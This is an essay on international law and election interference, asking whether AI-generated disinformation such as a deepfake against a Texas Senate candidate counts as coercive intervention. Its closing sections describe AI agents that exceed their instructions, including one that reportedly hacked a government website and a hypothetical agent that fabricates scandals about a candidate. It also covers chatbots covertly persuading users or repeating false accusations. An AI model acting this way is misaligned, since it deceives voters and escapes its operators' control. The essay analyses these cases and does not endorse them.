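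### A long history of propaganda

States have long deceived each other's populations, which seems to weaken the case for a customary rule against it. Corn cites one count of more than 10,000 Soviet disinformation operations during the Cold War and notes that the United States used deception too. States have also generally rejected proposals to ban propaganda. Willmer reports that in 1981 Western states unanimously opposed a General Assembly declaration on intervention because of its links to a "New International Information Order" under which spreading false or distorted news would have been unlawful.

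Secrecy provides a partial reply, because a government that hides an operation and later denies it is not claiming the legal right that the judges looked for in *Nicaragua*. States have also long accepted that their propaganda may not incite another country's population to revolt, a limit Wheatley traces to Vattel. But this limit does not cover the bribery video, because the video's makers are trying to win an election under the existing constitution, not to overthrow it.

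Wheatley cites a 2009 article by Maziar Jamnejad and Michael Wood for the view that political interference covers any involvement by one state in another's internal political processes and is in principle prohibited. Smulders cites the same article for the consensus that intervention must be coercive, so it should not be read as banning all foreign campaigning. Smulders also quotes a 1989 General Assembly resolution, adopted by 113 votes to 23 with 11 abstentions, that condemned outside activities intended to sway the results of national elections. Read literally, the resolution would cover Barack Obama's public warning in 2016 that Britain would be at the "back of the queue" for a trade deal if it left the European Union, and hardly anyone thinks that warning was unlawful.

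The main weakness of the broad view is that victim states rarely complain in legal terms. Ohlin notes that Obama accused Russia of violating "established international norms of behavior" in 2016 but pointedly did not say that it had broken international law. Ohlin suggests that the United States may have wanted to keep the option of doing similar things itself.

Obama's remark about Brexit also differs from the bribery video because he fabricated nothing and everyone knew who was speaking. These two differences can occur separately. The emails that Russian hackers took from the Democratic Party in 2016 were genuine, but Russia concealed its part in releasing them. Wheatley would exempt factual information, so on his view the leak alone would not be intervention. Corn cares more about concealment and would judge the leak together with the trolls and fake accounts around it. The argument that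 deceiving voters can be coercion is most persuasive when the content is false and the source is hidden.

### Who would decide what is false

A broad rule could also help governments that want to silence foreign critics. Iran's armed forces declared in 2020 that "engineering the public opinions on the eve of the elections" was gross intervention. China claims a right to stop overseas organisations from "fabricating and distorting facts" within its territory. Willmer warns that if democracies invoke non-intervention too freely against disinformation, they may inadvertently strengthen this view of sovereignty.

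Defenders of a broad rule have two decent answers. The first is that the rule binds only states, so independent foreign newspapers and exiles with video channels cannot break it. The second is that a finding of intervention would not suspend human rights law at home. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026) cites *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Ukraine had violated freedom of expression by convicting a man of spreading false information during a presidential campaign.

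Some of the worry remains. Usually no court has jurisdiction over such a dispute, so the offended government decides for itself whether a foreign broadcast was false and whether to take countermeasures. A rule against state fabrications from concealed sources would at least give it fewer grounds to act than a rule against "distorted" news.

### Self-determination as an alternative

Ohlin thinks lawyers are using the wrong rule. He would rely instead on the right of self-determination, under which all peoples may freely determine their political status. This right appears in Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a widely ratified UN treaty. On his account, the main victim in 2016 was the American people, not the American state, because Russia tried to substitute its own will for theirs. This approach avoids two of the hardest questions above, whether the interference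 was coercive and whether voters are part of the state.

Ohlin considers several objections. Lawyers mostly invoke self-determination when a people wants its own state, as in decolonisation or secession, and tend to forget about it afterwards. Ohlin replies that nothing in the law makes the right expire once the state exists. A critic might also say that the election result is by definition the people's will, so nobody can show that Russia distorted it. Ohlin responds by asking how the election would have gone without the interference, but that again raises the problem of measuring the interference's effect. He also says that if the United States has meddled in foreign elections, its breaches do not make Russia's conduct lawful.

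Self-determination probably describes the wrong better than non-intervention does, but it is less secure as a legal claim, since Ohlin himself says that the right has largely gone unused since decolonisation. In later work, Ohlin argues that foreigners may join a country's political debate only if they do not pose as insiders, and he would have social media companies label foreign posts. Willmer thinks this would stigmatise speech because of its origin and hamper open discussion across borders.

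### What states say about disinformation

States make customary law, though scholars can propose readings of the rule. Several states have published views on disinformation, and their differences matter a good deal to whether the bribery video counts as coercion. The right-hand column below is inferred from each state's wording.

| State | Position | Would it cover the video? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (2021) | Disinformation may be "akin to coercion" if it deliberately incites violent upheaval and so significantly impedes an election | Probably not, without violence |
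| Poland (2022) | Wide-scale, targeted disinformation is intervention, "in particular" when it results in civil unrest | Perhaps, as part of a large campaign |
| New Zealand (2020) | Coercion requires an intention to deprive a state of control over its sovereign functions | Unclear |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Electoral disinformation campaigns can be coercive | Probably, as part of a campaign |
| Austria (2024) | Large-scale disinformation may be intervention if a state uses it to compel another to change its behaviour | Perhaps, as part of a large campaign |

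Germany, the most careful of these states, compares disinformation that leads to riots with the support for insurgents that the Court condemned in *Nicaragua*, and insists on a detailed assessment of each case. It also says that pointed commentary, sharp criticism and persistent attempts at persuasion are not coercion in themselves. On this view, disinformation is coercive because of the violence and disruption that follow, so a lie that changes people's minds without violence or disruption would seem to fall outside the rule.

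Poland's phrase "in particular" suggests that unrest makes a case stronger but isn't necessary. Austria goes further in an example that Smulders quotes, in which a state spreads disinformation about corruption in another country's government, the population loses trust, and the government eventually resigns. Austria says that this would violate the non-intervention principle, although the example involves no unrest or tampering with voting machines. If this is unlawful, it is difficult to see why using disinformation to defeat a government at an election would be lawful.

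Other states have said less. Willmer notes that the United Kingdom defines coercion broadly but gave only examples of interference with technical election infrastructure. States that mention only such cases may think the rule covers nothing else, or may have strategic reasons for not mentioning other cases. In February 2026, Smulders found growing acceptance that disinformation can break the rule, but described that acceptance as limited and unspecific.

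### The Council of Europe looks for another instrument

European governments have begun to consider a separate legal instrument. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation distinct from the European Union, set up an expert committee on foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The European Union's diplomatic service defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour that threatens democratic values and processes. The term covers private actors as well as states, and true information as well as false. It is not a legal category, so calling an operation FIMI does not determine whether it is lawful.

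In its April 2026 study, the Council of Europe committee concluded that influence activities are prohibited intervention only if they reach the threshold of coercion, "as traditionally interpreted". Many practices associated with FIMI may therefore fall outside the rule. One of the committee's leading examples of FIMI is Doppelgänger, which used cloned websites of real news outlets to spread misleading stories about elections and about support for Ukraine. European authorities attribute the operation to actors linked to Russia.

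Council of Europe ministers took up the study in Chişinău on 15 May 2026. In their decision, *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2026), they instructed the Secretary General to submit proposals for negotiating a legal instrument, possibly a framework convention. They set no deadline and asked for a report "in due course".

Such an instrument might do little to clarify what coercion means. The experts agreed that one focused on building resilience, sharing good practice and cooperating across borders was feasible, but their governments disagreed about whether to make any of this conduct a crime. A convention would also bind only the states that joined it, and the states running the operations might not join.

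## How AI-generated influence operations fare under the rule

A real case very similar to the bribery video occurred during a Senate race in Texas in October 2026. The day after early voting began, an account on X posted a clip in which a man posing as a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee, falsely accused him of sexual abuse. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that the person whose identity the makers used said he was not the man in the video. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, concluded that the video was probably AI-generated.

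More than 850,000 people saw the accusation in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to Jessica Brandt in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. By the next morning, Google's Gemini, its AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. AI Overview cited sources, but none of them mentioned it.

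Chatbots sometimes avoid this failure. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that several chatbots all corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The difference is probably that fact-checkers had already addressed the monastery story, whereas nobody had yet published a rebuttal of the Talarico video.

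### Who made the Talarico video

Graphika, a social network analysis company, and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the group's older work, according to an Associated Press report published by MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). This is decent evidence of a common network, but it does not show who the network works for.

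WTOP's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025) reports that Germany blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for a Storm-1516 campaign before the February 2025 German election. If GRU officers also ran the Texas operation, the video is Russia's own conduct and nobody has to prove "effective control".

In *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, Bernhard and Hock (2026) examined data leaked in November 2026 from the devices of John Mark Dougan, a US citizen living in Russia whom they describe as the operation's architect. They found that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Russian think tank with government ties, had financed his work. A claimant would still need evidence that officials directed this particular operation or that the state itself supplied the money.

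The leak also suggests that AI hides less than one might fear. It can give an operation fluent English and invented faces, but someone still has to pay the people involved, and they still write to each other about the operation.

### Whether the video was coercive

The reserved domain is the easy part, and it makes no difference that the vote took place in one state of a federation.

Coercion is much harder to show. Nobody made a demand, so only the control model could apply, and under that model the clip raises the same doubts as the bribery video. Corn would presumably find intervention, while Germany probably would not, because no violence followed.

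The result of Wheatley's test depends on whether it is applied to the video alone or to the whole campaign. A single clip is unlikely to destroy a population's ability to choose. But Storm-1516 made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024, and researchers think the same network was behind a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, in 2026. Lawyers who assess the whole series have a stronger case that the test is met, but they also have to attribute more material to a state.

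The audience figure does not establish how severe the interference was. Texas has roughly 18 million registered voters, so even if every first-day viewer had been one of them, the video would have reached less than 5 per cent of the electorate. Many viewers surely lived elsewhere. The chatbots' answers reached other people, but nobody has published a count. Cobler (2026) reports in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* that Talarico won anyway, becoming the first Democrat elected to represent Texas in the Senate since 1988. A failed attempt can still be a breach, but his victory makes it difficult to argue that Texans lost control of the result.

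Intent looks like the stronger element, at least if that means intent to hurt the candidate. The makers chose the first days of voting and a type of accusation the group had used before. It is less clear whether they meant to take the choice away from voters. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said after a classified briefing that Russia was "throwing everything out there" to create a sense of chaos. An operation meant to spread general distrust may have no preferred outcome to impose.

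The chatbots make intent even harder to establish, because Brandt thinks it unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting them or simply benefited when they repeated its claims. Google and Microsoft were not acting for Russia, so their chatbots' answers are not Russian conduct but at most a consequence of it. A majority of the Tallinn experts accepted that coercion can work indirectly. On that view, the repetition could make a breach more severe, but it could not turn persuasion into coercion.

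### What governments called it

No government appears to have called the video a breach of international law. The public accusations came from two opposition politicians, Himes and Senator Mark Warner. Landay (2026), in *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, reports that neither the White House nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence immediately responded to a request for comment. The commentator Zev Shalev, in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (2026), found no statement issued by the eve of the election in which the intelligence director, the FBI or the federal cybersecurity agency named Russia.

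*Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) quotes Himes as seeing no capability or intent for "interference", by which he meant hacking election systems or changing votes, but "a pretty robust influence environment". His distinction resembles the one between tampering and persuasion in states' published positions, though his terms are not legal categories.

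Germany went further over its own election, summoning the Russian ambassador in December 2025. Euronews (2025) quotes its foreign ministry as promising "a series of countermeasures to make Russia pay a price". The ministry was probably using "countermeasures" in its everyday sense, not the legal sense, which would imply that Russia had breached international law. It didn't mention bringing Russia into compliance, and the one step it named was support for new European sanctions on individuals.

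### Romania's annulled election

Romania reacted far more drastically. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election with about 23 per cent of the vote. Ten days later the sitting president declassified intelligence reports about a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok. On 6 December, two days before the runoff and with voting abroad under way, the Constitutional Court annulled the entire election.

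In Ruling No. 32, the judges referred to the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, but they did not identify a decisive deepfake or explain how much of the campaign AI had produced. The intelligence reports dealt mainly with networks of coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's failure to treat Georgescu's videos as political advertising. It is therefore a stretch to call this the first election that AI overturned, as people often do. TikTok's recommendation system is itself a form of AI, but in that sense AI plays a part in every campaign on the platform.

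The Court acted on domestic grounds. Article 146(f) of the Romanian constitution requires it to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. The Court held that the campaign had manipulated voters, broken electoral law, relied on undeclared funding and denied the candidates equal opportunities. It did not need to find that a foreign state was responsible, let alone that the state had coerced Romania.

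Romanian officials accused Russia of hybrid attacks, and Russia denied interfering. The officials do not seem to have formally claimed that Russia broke the non-intervention rule, and such a claim would have been hard to prove. Romanian journalists later traced part of the TikTok promotion that helped Georgescu to a campaign paid for by the National Liberals, a domestic party.

Romania held a new election in May 2025, after the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing. The rerun may look like proof of coercion, because Romania had to cancel a vote and organise another, which it would never have done if left alone, and the Tallinn experts' definition of coercion includes forcing a state to act against its will.

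The argument that Romania's annulment of the election establishes coercion has two problems. First, the operators, whoever they were, presumably wanted Georgescu to win, so the annulment defeated their purpose. Romania acted against its wishes in the way that a householder does when buying a new lock after a burglary. Milanovic's example of cross-border pollution seems to fit here. Second, if a strong reaction could establish coercion, the legality of one state's conduct would depend on how cautious another state's judges were, and the same TikTok campaign would be lawful against a country whose court let the result stand.

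The annulment is better evidence of coercion under the control model, because the judges found that voters had not been able to choose freely. But only one national court made that finding, within days and under a different legal test. A rerun would show coercion more directly if the foreign state had aimed to get the election cancelled, for instance to discredit elections or keep an incumbent in office, but someone would have to prove that aim.

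### How far AI can move opinion

The argument that deception takes control away from voters depends partly on how well the deception works. Two experiments published in 2026 give very different impressions of its effectiveness.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did. AI moved it a further 4.6 points. AI also beat professional canvassers, and raised more than three times as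 much for a charity as they did.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Worryingly for elections, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

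Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to daily life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

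The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument.

Both experiments tested conversations about policies, whereas the Talarico video shows a man claiming that a candidate abused him. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found AI conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a static AI-written message, which might suggest that a video would also be less persuasive than a conversation. But a written argument about policy is a poor guide to how persuasive such an accusation would be on video.

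Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This is somewhat reassuring, but a successful covert operation might have gone unnoticed.

### Secrecy and severity as tests

These results seem to count against treating secrecy as a sign of coercive power, since open persuasion worked about ten times as well as covert persuasion. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, while people in the open conversation received concentrated persuasion. A fairer reading is that hiding the attempt to persuade also limits the opportunities for it.

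Corn is concerned with a different secret, the speaker's identity. A foreign state could run a chatbot that argues openly for a candidate while concealing who pays for it, which would combine the stronger method with the concealment that troubles him. The experiments do not show how much voters would discount the argument if they knew its source. Secrecy may therefore still matter to whether an operation is wrongful, but it should not replace evidence of the operation's effect.

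The severity of an operation depends as much on the size of its audience as on its effect per person. Suppose that one voter in ten, in an electorate of ten million, uses a chatbot that a foreign state controls. A shift of 1 percentage point among them is 10,000 people, and a shift of 21 points is 210,000. Either shift could decide a close race but not a landslide. These figures likely overstate the effect on votes, since people who change their minds about one policy may well vote as before. A government applying a severity test would need to know the operation's reach, its effect per person, how long that effect lasts and how close the race is, but it will rarely know more than the reach.

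### Whether AI needs a new definition of coercion

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law*, Benincasa (2023) argues for revisiting the definition of coercion. States wrote their positions from 2019 onwards with bots, trolls and targeted advertising in mind, before generative AI could automate the content as well as its distribution. He wants democracies to specify which methods or effects make disinformation coercive, so that they can respond jointly and lawfully. He also notes that states had never directly alleged a breach over disinformation; clearer positions would at least remove one excuse for not doing so.

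So far, AI has mostly made old methods cheaper by letting a much smaller staff carry them out. Brandt recalls that Russia placed articles in real outlets through a false persona in 2016 and recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated stories for small and medium-sized outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

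A definition that depended on AI would also produce strange distinctions. Farid called the fake newscast about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake" and thought AI had probably generated the Talarico video. Under such a definition, Ohio could have a weaker legal complaint than Texas just because the fake newscast used simpler technology. The existing elements already allow scale, concealment and intent to be considered, and AI can affect all three without becoming an element itself.

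The best candidate for a real change of category is probably a chatbot that a large part of a population relies on for information and that a foreign government secretly steers, rather than the deepfake. Wheatley doubted that an outside power could control another country's information environment, but such a government would come closer than any broadcaster has. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. If a trusted assistant withheld the correct polling date or invented evidence on request, that would be manipulation. The existing control model would cover even this if the effect were large enough, though the eight-week experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would be.

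### Agents that exceed their instructions

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, create a problem that propagandists did not. In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem lists several incidents from 2026 in which agents broke into computer systems on their own, including an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website without instructions. She asks what would follow if a state's defensive AI mounted an operation against another state without its operators' knowledge. She is writing about sovereignty, but the question is harder for non-intervention, which requires intent.

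Suppose a foreign ministry tells an AI agent to improve its country's reputation abroad. The agent concludes that a hostile candidate is the main obstacle and floods her constituency with fabricated scandals. The operation can probably be attributed to the state, because the ministry is a state organ and the agent is its tool. Intent is harder to establish, as with the malware that spread to an election commission, and states that require intent would probably find no intervention.

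An intent requirement can still cover election interference carried out by an AI agent. If officials told the agent to make the candidate lose, they intended the interference even if the agent chose the lies. If they discovered what it was doing and left it running, they would find it hard to call the rest an accident. But a state could escape the rule if it gave an innocent instruction, did not check the results and can plausibly say so, which gives states a reason not to check. Lawyers could respond by treating recklessness as enough, but states have not clearly accepted this.

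### Companies and owners

A wider gap is that the rule does not cover private actors, whatever their intent or effect. In January 2025, about six weeks before Germany's federal election, Elon Musk hosted a live conversation on X, which he owns, with Alice Weidel, leader of the far-right party AfD. He was acting as a private person, so the rule did not apply to him.

AI companies may become more influential than platform owners. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies that supply them could favor one side by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for. A firm that did this in a foreign election might break that country's electoral law, but the non-intervention rule would apply only if the firm's conduct were attributable to a state.

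The firm's home state may have a duty of its own. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. Even if it does, a victim state would have to show that the home state knew about the conduct, and that the conduct would have violated the victim's rights if a state had carried it out. For a chatbot that slants its answers, the second requirement depends on whether such conduct is coercive, which is disputed.
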